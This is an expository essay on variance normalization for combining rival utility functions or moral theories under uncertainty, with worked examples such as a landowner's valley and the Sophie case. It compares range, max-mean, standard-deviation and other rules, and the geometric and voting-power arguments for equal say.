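# Variance Normalization of Rival Utility Functions and the Choice of Reference Distribution

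## Why rival utility functions need a common scale

Variance normalization puts several utility functions on one scale, so that someone who does not know which is right can weigh them against each other. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Moral philosophers need a common scale for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Economists needed one too when they tried to add up different people's satisfactions, and the same need arises for an artificial agent that is uncertain of its objective. In all these cases the numbers have no shared unit, so adding them directly can give absurd results. Variance normalization rescales each function so that all have the same spread.

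A small invented case is enough to show the whole method. A landowner has to decide what to do with a valley. She gives 60% credence to the view that only benefits to people matter and 40% to the view that only wildlife matters. Credence here is the probability she gives to a view's being right, and each view is a value hypothesis, meaning one candidate utility function that she thinks may be the right one. Her options, with the utility of each under the two hypotheses, are these:

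| Option | People | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Closed reserve | 2 | 40 |
| Open woodland | 4 | 40 |
| Golf course | 4 | 20 |
| Housing | 10 | 20 |

### What a utility function leaves open

The numbers in a utility function rank outcomes and determine which gambles are worth taking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences over gambles meet four conditions, the agent always maximizes the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and its rankings must not be circular. If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse must be exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, a preference between two gambles must not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

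Under the people hypothesis, an even chance of housing or a closed reserve has an expected utility of 6, which beats the certainty of open woodland at 4. Multiplying every number in that column by 5 and adding 100 makes housing worth 150, woodland 120 and the reserve 110. The gamble is then worth 130 and still beats the woodland. In general, the expected value of k·u + b is k times the expected value of u, plus b, so no comparison between gambles can reverse as long as k is positive. The original and rescaled columns therefore describe the same preferences.

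MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, state the point for choice-worthiness, the word that this literature uses for how strongly a theory favours an option, and which plays the part of utility. A theory measurable in this way is on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences have a meaning: under the people hypothesis the step from woodland to housing is three times the step from reserve to woodland, whatever version of the function one writes down. The size of the unit has none. (Some moral theories only rank options and give no meaningful differences at all; for those there is no spread to measure, and the book turns to a different voting rule.)

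Ratios of utility differences are meaningful within one utility function but not across two. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Given only their two utility functions, it is meaningless to claim that the difference in utility between Alice's options is twice as great as the difference between Bob's.

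### The credence-weighted sum

The natural way to act on several value hypotheses at once is to treat them as one treats uncertainty about facts. A doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has will prefer a drug that nearly cures both to a drug that cures one and kills in the case of the other. She weighs how likely each possibility is and how much hangs on it. Applied to value hypotheses, the rule is

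W(a) = c₁·u₁(a) + c₂·u₂(a) + …

where a is an option, u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the credences. The agent picks the option with the highest W. The moral-uncertainty literature calls this maximizing expected choice-worthiness.

For the landowner, open woodland scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 40 = 18.4 and housing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so woodland is best. But the wildlife function has no fixed unit, so she could just as well have written 4 and 2 instead of 40 and 20. Woodland then scores 4.0 and housing 6.8, so she should build, even though neither her credences nor the hypotheses have changed. Housing is best whenever the wildlife column is multiplied by a factor below 0.45, and woodland is best for any factor above that.

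With three options, rescaling can make a compromise win. MacAskill and colleagues consider two equally credible theories. The first gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 90 and 100. Without rescaling, the averages are 5, 49.5 and 50, so C wins narrowly. Dividing the second theory's values by ten changes the averages to 5, 9 and 5, so B, which is nearly the best option under both theories, wins easily.

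Without a common scale, a credence-weighted sum of utility functions tends to favour whichever function produces large numbers. In the extreme case, called domination, one hypothesis determines the choice although its credence is low. Armstrong gives an example from population ethics in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of the people in them, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose that an agent in an empty universe can create one person with welfare 10 or a thousand people with welfare 1 each, and has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. (Armstrong's case has this structure, but the figures here are illustrative.) The first option scores 10 and the second scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the 1% hypothesis determines the choice. Armstrong then adds a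 theory that multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population, and a third option of creating ten thousand people. If each has welfare 0.1, that option's value under the new theory is a number about 3,000 digits long. Weighting it by a credence of one in a trillion removes only about twelve digits, so the new theory still determines the choice.

Two theories can be put on a common scale by setting them equal in a particular case, but the result depends on the case chosen. For average and total utilitarianism, the obvious case is a world with one inhabitant, where average and total welfare are the same. The example above used this case, and under it the total view determines nearly every real decision, since real decisions involve billions of people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that if the two are instead set equal at some enormous population, the average view determines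 nearly everything.

A second attempt to set a common scale fails because the exchange rate depends on which lives are used to set it. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Both it and utilitarianism imply that saving two identical lives is exactly twice as good as saving one, so this comparison might seem to provide a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test it on two people, Annie and Betty, to whom a drug would give nine more years each. Let the prioritarian value of a life be the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving the second adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian count and 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals between 16 and 17 utilitarian units (the book rounds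 the gain to 0.5 and gets 18). MacAskill and colleagues allow that some pairs of theories share a unit, and recommend variance normalization for those that do not.

### From interpersonal comparison to uncertain agents

Economists faced the problem when comparing the welfare of different people. Alfred Marshall took individual welfare to be fully comparable, and Lionel Robbins took it not to be comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that people often make judgements that Robbins's view rules out but that don't require Marshall's, and he set out a continuum of assumptions between the two. For moral theories, Lockhart (2000), in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, proposed that in any situation the best option should count as equally right under every theory, and the worst likewise. MacAskill proposed equal variance instead in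 his 2014 doctoral thesis, and the paper with Cotton-Barratt and Ord and the 2020 book developed the argument that equal variance gives theories of equal credence equal influence. Armstrong, who worked on the question with MacAskill, Ord and Cotton-Barratt, restated the proposal for an agent that has several candidate utility functions and chooses among policies, which are rules that fix what the agent does in every situation. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization, like other methods that avoid comparing theories directly, sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite sequence according to every theory in which the agent has any credence.

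### Measuring spread

A normalization is a rule that picks one scale for each utility function so that the functions can be added. Variance normalization picks the scale based on how widely the function's values are spread under a reference distribution, which is a probability distribution over options, states, outcomes or policies. For the landowner, the simplest reference distribution gives each of her four options a probability of one quarter.

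The mean of a utility function is its average value under the reference distribution. For the people hypothesis it is (2 + 4 + 4 + 10) / 4 = 5. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean. The differences are −3, −1, −1 and 5, and their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 25, so the variance is 9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 3, and is in the same units as the original utilities. An option's z-score is its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation. Housing has a z-score of 5/3, or about 1.67, the woodland and the golf course about −0.33 each, and the reserve −1.

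The wildlife column has a mean of 30, and every option lies 10 away from it. The variance is therefore 100 and the standard deviation is 10, which gives z-scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

Variance squares each value's distance from the mean, so values far from the mean weigh heavily. Housing accounts for 25 of the 36 points in the people column's sum of squared deviations. If the reference distribution left housing out and weighted the other three options equally, the column's standard deviation would drop from 3 to about 0.94. The method divides by the standard deviation, so every difference under the people hypothesis, including the one housing makes, would then count more than three times as much.

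### The procedure

Variance voting is the name MacAskill and colleagues give to the decision rule that results. Step by step:

1. Choose a reference distribution.
2. Measure the standard deviation of each utility function on it.
3. Divide each function by its own standard deviation.
4. Multiply each result by the credence in that hypothesis.
5. Add up the products for each option.
6. Choose the option with the highest total.

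Dividing a utility function by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary unit, because multiplying the function by k also multiplies its standard deviation by k. The landowner gets the same answer whether she writes her wildlife figures as 40 and 20 or as 4 and 2.

The list does not include subtracting the mean, although a z-score requires it. Subtracting a constant from one hypothesis's numbers lowers every option's total by the same amount, the credence times the constant, so the gaps between options don't change and only the divisor matters. Armstrong makes the same observation about sums of utilities over policies. In the landowner's case, the totals with and without subtraction differ by 2.2 for all four options, as the second and third columns of figures below show.

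| Option | Raw sum | Divided by standard deviation, equal probabilities | Sum of z-scores, equal probabilities | Divided by standard deviation, district probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reserve | 17.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.07 |
| Open woodland | 18.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.47 |
| Golf course | 10.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 2.13 |
| Housing | 14.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.33 |

A utility function that gives every option the same value has a standard deviation of zero, so it cannot be normalized by dividing by it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a function unchanged, which does not affect the ranking of options because it adds the same amount to every option's total.

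Under variance voting, the landowner should build houses if the reference distribution gives every outcome the same probability. The last column of the table changes only the reference distribution. Suppose she bases it on what usually happens to valleys in her district, where half become housing, 40% golf courses, 10% open woodland and none closed reserves. The people hypothesis takes the value 10 half of the time and 4 the other half, so its standard deviation is still 3. The wildlife hypothesis takes the value 20 nine times out of ten, and its standard deviation falls from 10 to 6. Dividing by 6 instead of 10 gives differences in value for wildlife two thirds more weight, and open woodland now beats housing by 3.47 to 3.33.

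## Ways to measure the spread of a utility function

The divisor can be any statistic that, like the standard deviation, scales with the utilities and does not change when a constant is added to them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare six normalization rules built on such statistics. In the formulas below, p(a) is the probability of option a under the reference distribution, μ is the mean of the utility function u, and m is its median, the value with half of the probability on either side.

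- Range: max u − min u, the distance from the worst option to the best.
- Max-mean: max u − μ, the distance from the average option to the best.
- Mean-min: μ − min u, the distance from the worst option to the average.
- Standard deviation: √( Σ p(a)·(u(a) − μ)² ).
- Mean absolute deviation from the median: Σ p(a)·|u(a) − m|.
- Mean absolute difference: Σ Σ p(a)·p(b)·|u(a) − u(b)|, the average gap between two options drawn at random.

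Each rule computes its statistic for every utility function and divides the function by the result, so the statistic becomes 1 for all of them. The fourth rule is variance normalization, because equal standard deviations imply equal variances. The last three rules take account of every option but give different weight to options far from the middle. An option ten units from the middle adds a hundred times as much to the variance as an option one unit away, but only ten times as much to the mean absolute deviation.

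With equal probabilities, the landowner's four options give six pairs of divisors. Housing is the best option once the wildlife column is scaled down, relative to the people column, to less than 0.45 of its original size, so she should build whenever the wildlife divisor is more than about 2.2 times the people divisor.

| Rule | People divisor | Wildlife divisor | Ratio | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
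| Range | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | Housing |
| Max-mean | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | Open woodland |
| Mean-min | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | Housing |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | Housing |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | Housing |
| Mean absolute difference | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | Housing |

Max-mean reverses the decision because housing scores far above the other three options in the people column. This puts the column's maximum far from its mean, so max-mean divides the column by a large number.

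Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule because it amounts to giving each person's worst outcome the value 0 and their best the value 1. Lockhart proposes applying the same rule to moral theories, using only the options in a single decision. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates on the same fixed scale.

Max-mean and mean-min first appeared as objections to the zero-one rule. Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), doubted that the rule was especially fair, because one could just as symmetrically give the worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options sum to 1. With n options, the distances from the worst option sum to n(μ − min u), so Sen's alternative is mean-min as long as n is the same for everyone. Sepielli, in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), called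 Lockhart's principle arbitrary and asked why one should not equalize the mean and the maximum instead. Neither recommended his alternative. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord introduced the three remaining rules.

### The economists' case for equal ranges

The zero-one rule has had a formal defence in economics since the 1990s. It starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of plausible conditions. One of these conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that this condition must be dropped if the strength of preferences is to count, because we can learn that Ann prefers tea to coffee more strongly than Bob prefers coffee to tea only by seeing how each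 of them compares the two drinks with other things. They therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by no longer requiring society to ignore the intensity of preferences. They prove that only one rule for preferences over gambles meets the weakened conditions. This rule, which they call relative utilitarianism, scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof, in which it is easier to see what each assumption does. They build on a theorem of John Harsanyi's from 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's too, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If society is also indifferent whenever everyone is, then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. Börgers and Choo define the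 exchange rate between two people in terms of probabilities. Move a little probability from one person's worst outcome to her best, and ask how much must move from the other person's best to his worst for society to be indifferent. Three assumptions then determine the weights:

1. Separability: the exchange rate between two people depends on their own preferences and nobody else's. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's preferences.
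2. Invariance: some options are redundant, meaning that everyone regards them as equivalent to some gamble over the remaining options. If people change their minds only about which gamble a redundant option is equivalent to, the exchange rates stay the same. Börgers and Choo show that, with enough variety of preferences, this makes each person's weight a constant.
3. Anonymity: society treats people symmetrically, so the constants are equal.

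Variance normalization violates the second assumption. A redundant option always lies between a person's best and worst options, so moving it cannot change the range of her utilities. But if the reference distribution gives that option any probability, moving it changes the standard deviation, and so her weight. Someone who thinks that the middling options bear on how much is at stake for a person, or for a moral theory, has no reason to accept invariance.

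The proof also requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people, and it covers most but not all combinations of preferences. Börgers and Choo present their assumptions as a description of how a planner might choose, and they call the moral plausibility of those assumptions irrelevant to their purpose. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, had derived the same rule from different conditions. Börgers and Choo found errors in the main result and the proof of her 1998 paper on the subject, and did not know whether anyone could repair them.

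Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the zero-one rule by adding a single condition. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. Nearly everyone would accept this condition, but the conclusion depends on what "equally strong" means. They measure the strength of a person's preference by how much probability would have to shift from that person's worst outcome to their best to matter just as much, so the full distance from worst to best has strength 1 for everybody by definition. They acknowledge that this is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not. For moral theories, the corresponding judgement would be that every theory has the same amount at stake between its best and worst options.

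### Four shapes of theory

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say, under which value hypotheses with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They begin with four kinds of theory that distribute value over options very differently. The illustrative figures below use 100 equally probable options in each case.

A bipolar theory sorts options into two groups with a wide gap between them, like the view that violating rights is forbidden and everything else is permitted. The example in the table has 50 options at 0 and 50 at 1. An outlier theory rates most options about the same and a few as extremely good or extremely bad, say 98 at 0, one at −1 and one at +1. A top-heavy theory has 99 options at 0 and one at −1, and a bottom-heavy theory has 99 at 0 and one at +1. The table gives the distance between each theory's best and worst options after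 the theory is rescaled so that the statistic in the first column equals 1.

| Statistic set to 1 | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

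The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, yet under max-mean the top-heavy theory's one disaster counts 99 times as much as the bottom-heavy theory's one triumph. A randomly chosen option is almost always as good as possible under the top-heavy theory, so that theory's maximum is only 0.01 above its mean, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies its utilities by 100. Under mean-min, the triumph counts 99 times as much as the disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because they see no reason to treat unlikely triumphs differently from unlikely disasters.

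### Armstrong's case for max-mean

Armstrong gives a reason for treating max-mean and mean-min differently, though he is writing about an agent choosing among policies. In his view, the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from what a random policy would produce to what the best policy would produce. Max-mean normalization makes the difference in utility between those two outcomes the same for every utility function. No agent is trying to reach the worst policy, so he finds little meaning in mean-min.

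A later post, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, interprets most of the rules as prices. The max-mean divisor is what an agent would pay, in units of its own utility, to take control from a process that chooses at random. The range is what it would pay to take control from a nemesis that wants the worst for it. The mean-min divisor is what it would pay to replace the nemesis with the random process. The mean absolute difference is what it would pay, on average, to swap the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance does not fit this scheme because it depends on squared utilities, so variance normalization lacks the plain interpretation that the other rules have, although this does not make its results any worse.

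Armstrong also worries that a rule which depends on the worst possible outcome invites extortion. He does not explain how, but a small calculation suggests one way. Suppose a threat lowers the outlier theory's worst option from −1 to −100. Under range normalization, the theory's range grows from 2 to 101, so the step from an ordinary option to its best one counts about 50 times less, and the theory loses nearly all its influence on every other matter. Under max-mean, the mean falls only from 0 to −0.99, and the step counts half as much as before. Variance normalization does worse than either, because it squares the new outcome's large distance from the mean, and the step counts about 70 times less.

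Max-mean has an equally large weakness in a different case. Suppose one option brings about both the top-heavy theory's disaster and the bottom-heavy theory's triumph. Under max-mean, avoiding the disaster is worth 100 and securing the triumph is worth 1.01, so the top-heavy theory determines the choice once its credence passes 1%. Armstrong's argument explains why the distance from random to best matters to an agent, but not why a theory with almost nothing to gain over a random policy should have its remaining concerns multiplied by a hundred. That multiplication brings back the domination that normalization was meant to prevent.

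The random policy itself gave Armstrong doubts a little later, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. If an agent acts by producing text, and a random policy produces random text, then an option with a short name comes up more often than one with a long name. A random policy also includes options that no candidate utility function would recommend. The landowner's golf course is one. It is no better than open woodland under either hypothesis, yet it supplies a quarter of both means. (Adding a duplicate of an existing option shifts the mean too.)

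His replacement is a random dictator: one draws a value hypothesis with probability equal to its credence and follows the policy that is best under it. Each utility function is then divided by the difference between its maximum and its expected value under this lottery. This avoids having to define a random action, and the lottery never picks an option that is bad under every hypothesis.

Armstrong points out a problem he calls double counting, whose size can be calculated for two hypotheses. Let their credences be c₁ and c₂, and let g₁ be how much worse the second hypothesis's best policy is than the first's, as judged by the first. Define g₂ the same way with the roles swapped. The random dictator follows the second hypothesis's policy with probability c₂, so the first utility function falls short of its maximum by c₂·g₁ on average. Dividing each function by its average shortfall and multiplying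 by its credence gives factors of c₁/(c₂·g₁) and c₂/(c₁·g₂). Apart from the g terms, the ratio between these factors is c₁² to c₂², so credences of 90% and 10% count as 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong suggests taking square roots of the credences, but finds that the obvious fixes make the result jump when a credence approaches zero or two utility functions become alike.

### Sophie, and why the middle of the distribution matters

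Range normalization treats top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories alike, so the asymmetry objection does not apply to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because of how it handles a different pair of theories. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory with bounded value, which ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying to him.

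Suppose the family has four members and each life saved is worth one unit on the utilitarian scale, which runs from −10 billion to +10 billion. With both ranges set to 1, lying loses the full range of 1 under the absolutist theory, because that theory recognizes only two levels. Saving four people is worth 4 divided by 20 billion. The credence-weighted loss from lying is then 0.01, and the gain is about 0.0000000002, so Sophie must let her family die. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the verdict would be the same with a credence of 0.000001% in absolutism. The utilitarian theory loses because its range depends only on its best and worst outcomes, which include catastrophes that Sophie will never face.

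Her absolutist theory is bipolar and her utilitarianism is an outlier theory, so the 100-option versions show how the other rules affect such a pair. Between two different options drawn at random, the bipolar theory prefers one about half of the time and the outlier theory about 4% of the time. The rules don't change these frequencies, but they do change how much the outlier theory's rare preferences count.

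The first case is an extreme choice, in which the outlier theory's best option is available but the bipolar theory forbids it. Under range normalization, the outlier theory gains 0.5 and the bipolar theory loses 1, so the option is chosen only if credence in the outlier theory is above 67%. Under the other rules, the bipolar theory loses 2. The outlier theory gains 7.1 with standard deviations, 25 with mean absolute differences and 50 with deviations from the median, which lowers the credence it needs to 22%, 7.3% and 3.8% respectively. With the mean absolute difference, the frequency and strength of a theory's preferences cancel out, in the sense that the average gap between two random options is the same for both theories. Deviation from the median gives even more weight to rare, strong preferences, so a theory that is nearly always indifferent can overrule its rival with very little credence.

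Sophie's decision is an ordinary one for utilitarianism, since four lives are a tiny part of its scale. We can represent this in the model by raising one of the outlier theory's ordinary options from 0 to 0.01 and supposing that the bipolar theory forbids that option. This barely changes the outlier theory's spread. For the small gain to outweigh the prohibition, the outlier theory needs about 200 times as much credence as the bipolar theory under range normalization, 28 times as much with standard deviations, 8 times with mean absolute differences and 4 times with deviations from the median. All three spread measures give the outlier theory more influence over ordinary decisions than the range does, and the standard deviation gives it the least of the three.

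Variance normalization may still forbid Sophie to lie. If the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, its standard deviation is 0.5, so lying lowers its normalized utility by 2, or 0.02 once weighted by her credence of 1%. Saving four lives outweighs that only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is below about 200 lives. Suppose the reference distribution gives a probability of one in a trillion to outcomes at either bound. Squaring the bound of ten billion lives and dividing by a trillion gives 100 million, so those outcomes alone raise the standard deviation to 10,000 lives, and Sophie must still tell the truth. The same outcomes add only a hundredth of a life to the mean absolute deviation from the median. If ordinary options differ from the median by about ten lives on average, normalizing by that measure means she should lie, by a margin of about twenty to one.

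The case is a good objection to range normalization, which is the only measure Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it against. It gives variance no advantage over the two measures that do not square differences, and it counts against variance if the reference distribution includes remote catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not claim clear intuitions about how the three should rank. In their drawings, deviation from the median gives the bipolar theory less weight relative to the other theories than variance does, and the mean absolute difference gives top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories slightly more weight relative to outlier theories. They concede that other cases might count against any of the three, and they prefer variance because of two formal accounts of equal say, one based on geometry and one on voting power.

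## Why equal variance is said to give equal influence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal say by appealing to neutrality. They argue that a rule for deciding under uncertainty about values should not favour a hypothesis because of its content. If someone is nearly certain of one hypothesis, the rule should not regularly recommend options that are terrible according to that hypothesis. They imagine a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value under both views, the second view outweighs utilitarianism, and she must not lie even to save billions of people.

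A normalization meant to prevent this can rest on three different claims, which are easiest to see with people in place of theories. The first is that the gap between best and worst outcomes really is the same size for everyone. The second is that a few people have far stronger preferences than the rest, but a fair society should cap their influence. The third is that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, but the group should still use a common scale so that it can reach an equitable agreement.

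Variance normalization of value hypotheses could describe how the hypotheses really compare, deliberately cap real differences in stakes, or treat the hypotheses fairly when no comparison between them exists. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do not choose between these interpretations, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. MacAskill and colleagues defend only the third. They consider equal say a plausible principle for theories that have no common unit, but an implausible way to discover such a unit.

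### Influence as distance from indifference

A hypothesis with a uniform utility function, one that gives every option the same value, never affects a choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis's influence by the distance from its utility function to the nearest uniform one. To define the distance, they treat each option's value as a coordinate. The landowner has four options, so her people hypothesis is the point (2, 4, 4, 10) in a four-dimensional space, and the uniform functions form the line of points (a, a, a, a).

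The Euclidean distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The people hypothesis is nearest to the uniform function whose value a is the mean, 5. The squared differences then add up to 36, so the distance is 6. The wildlife hypothesis, (40, 40, 20, 20), is nearest to the uniform function with the value 30, at a distance of √400 = 20. Giving the two hypotheses equal influence means dividing the first by 6 and the second by 20, which has the same effect as dividing by their standard deviations, 3 and 10.

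The distance equals the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of options, because the variance is the average of the squared differences and the distance uses their sum. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord omit this factor and state that the distance equals the standard deviation. The slip is harmless when every hypothesis covers the same n options, since the factor is then the same for all of them, but it matters when averaging over decisions of different sizes. Suppose half of the decisions an agent might face have 2 options and half have 50. One hypothesis has a standard deviation of 1 in every 2-option decision and is indifferent in every 50-option decision, and a rival has the opposite pattern. Their average standard deviations are equal, but the rival's average distance is five times as great, so normalizing by distance would shrink the rival to a fifth of its size relative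 to the first. Multiplying each squared difference by the option's probability before summing removes the factor and also covers options with unequal probabilities.

Other distances lead to other rules. The l1 distance adds up the differences without squaring them, and the l-infinity distance is the largest single difference. For the landowner they give these results:

| Distance | Nearest uniform value | People | Wildlife | Equivalent rule |
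|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Mean | 6 | 20 | Standard deviation |
| l1 | Median | 8 | 40 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| l-infinity | Midpoint of best and worst | 4 | 10 | Range |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain the idea by imagining that every hypothesis starts out uniform, with an equal amount of credit to use for moving values away from uniformity. The credit needed depends on how distance is measured. Suppose 100 options all start at 0. Raising four of them to 1 takes four times as much credit as raising one under l1 distance, about twice as much under Euclidean distance, and the same amount under l-infinity distance. Which distance is right depends on what influence is, which can't be determined from geometry.

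Euclidean distance is special in treating all directions in the space alike, but a direction here is a mixture of options. Treating directions alike implies, for example, that raising one option by 1 gives a hypothesis about as much influence as raising two options by 0.71 each, which isn't obviously right. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct, and that the choice may come down to mathematical taste. They conclude only that a normalization should correspond to some natural distance. This excludes max-mean and mean-min, but leaves an infinite family of rules, of which the three in the table are the most distinctive.

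### Influence as voting power

Their other argument relies less on taste. In voting theory, a person's voting power is the probability that her vote decides an election, assuming that every way the others might vote is equally likely. Hypotheses have credences instead of votes, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how a tiny rise in one hypothesis's credence would affect the agent's choices, assuming complete ignorance about how the rest of the credence is divided.

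Suppose an agent is choosing between options A and B. Let S be the credence-weighted sum before the agent's credence in a normalized utility function u rises by a small amount p. The new sum is (1 − p)·S + p·u. If u is higher for A than for B by d, the agent switches from B to A when S was higher for B by less than about p·d. For small p, the probability that S was that close to a tie is proportional to p·d, so tripling d triples the probability that the agent switches.

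For example, suppose the gap between the two options under S is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and the credence rises by 0.001. If d is 2, the rise changes the choice from B to A with probability 0.002/20, or 0.0001. If d is 6, the probability is 0.0003.

Averaged over all pairs of options, the probability that a small rise in a hypothesis's credence changes the choice is proportional to the mean absolute difference, which is the average of d ignoring its sign. If the mean absolute difference is equal across hypotheses, a small rise in credence is equally likely to change the choice whichever hypothesis receives it.

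According to the hypothesis, a switch from B to A also improves the choice by d. The expected improvement is the probability of the switch times d, so it is proportional to d². In the example it is 0.0002 for a gap of 2 and 0.0018 for a gap of 6. The average of d² over all pairs is twice the variance, so equal variance makes the expected improvement equal for all hypotheses. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove the result for the mean absolute difference in full, and obtain the variance result by multiplying each step by d.

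They prefer to count the improvement, because a utilitarian cares far less about getting their way over a pinprick than over the deaths of a million people. Counting the improvement makes a large difference for theories with rare, strong preferences. If the bipolar and outlier theories have 100 options and both have a mean absolute difference of 1, a small rise in credence is equally likely to change a decision under either theory, but the average improvement per change is 2 for the bipolar theory and about 25 for the outlier theory. Variance normalization compensates by scaling down the outlier theory's utilities.

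An improvement has to be measured in some unit, and the lack of a common unit was the original problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that the scale used for choosing also be the scale used for measuring improvements, and they prove that only variance normalization then gives every hypothesis the same expected improvement. The result depends on this requirement. If one instead measured each improvement as a fraction of the hypothesis's range, equal expected improvement would require multiplying each function by its range and dividing it by its variance. The outlier theory's best and worst options would then be 50 times as far apart as the bipolar theory's, compared with 7 times under variance normalization.

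Variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take this as a reason to prefer it. The arguments agree partly because of algebra. The average squared gap between random pairs is twice the average squared distance from the mean, whereas with absolute values the two averages are different statistics. The voting argument is the better of the two because it gives a reason for squaring. A stronger preference is more likely to change the choice, and the change is worth more when it happens. MacAskill and colleagues also find this argument more compelling.

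### What the theorem assumes

The voting-power theorem requires five assumptions about which decisions the agent may face and how her credence may be divided:

- Smoothness: the values of the credence-weighted sum have a continuous probability distribution, so that exact ties have probability zero.
- Boundedness: the rate at which small rises in credence change choices has a finite average over all decisions.
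- Symmetry: relabelling the options makes no difference to any probability. No option is more likely than another to come out best, or to be nearly tied with a given rival.
- Full support: almost no combination of values for the options is ruled out in advance.
- Independence: whether one option is available does not depend on which other options are available.

The theorem also determines the reference distribution. In its formula, the weight of a pair of options is the chance of facing one multiplied by the chance of facing the other, so each option counts in proportion to the prior probability that it will be available. The formula uses prior probabilities because updated ones would change the scale whenever the agent learned something. The probability that the agent would choose an option doesn't affect its weight. If the landowner is equally likely to have the option of building a golf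 course and the option of building houses, the two count equally, even if she would never build the golf course.

The independence assumption fails in ordinary life, where options come in groups. Suppose someone will have to decide either what to do with a valley or how to run a hospital, but will never have to choose between a valley option and a hospital option. Under one hypothesis, her two valley options have values 0 and 2, and her two hospital options have values 100 and 102. The standard deviation is about 50 over all four options but only 1 within either decision. Dividing by 50 leaves the hypothesis with almost no influence, although the gap of 100 between the two groups, which produced the large divisor, cannot affect any choice she will make.

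Symmetry fails when most hypotheses agree about something. Suppose that a council must choose between building a library, a clinic and a waste dump, and that each is equally likely to be available. One hypothesis gives them the values 5, 4 and 0, and a second gives them 1, 2 and 0. Both rank the dump last, so only the choice between library and clinic is in doubt. The hypotheses differ by one unit on that choice, in opposite directions. But the first has a standard deviation of 2.16 and the second 0.82, because the first places the dump much further below the other options. After normalization, the clinic's lead under the second hypothesis is 2.6 times the library's lead under the first, so the council should build the library only if its credence in the first hypothesis is above 73%. By the voting-power calculation, a small rise in credence brings the second hypothesis seven times as much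 expected improvement in this choice as it brings the first.

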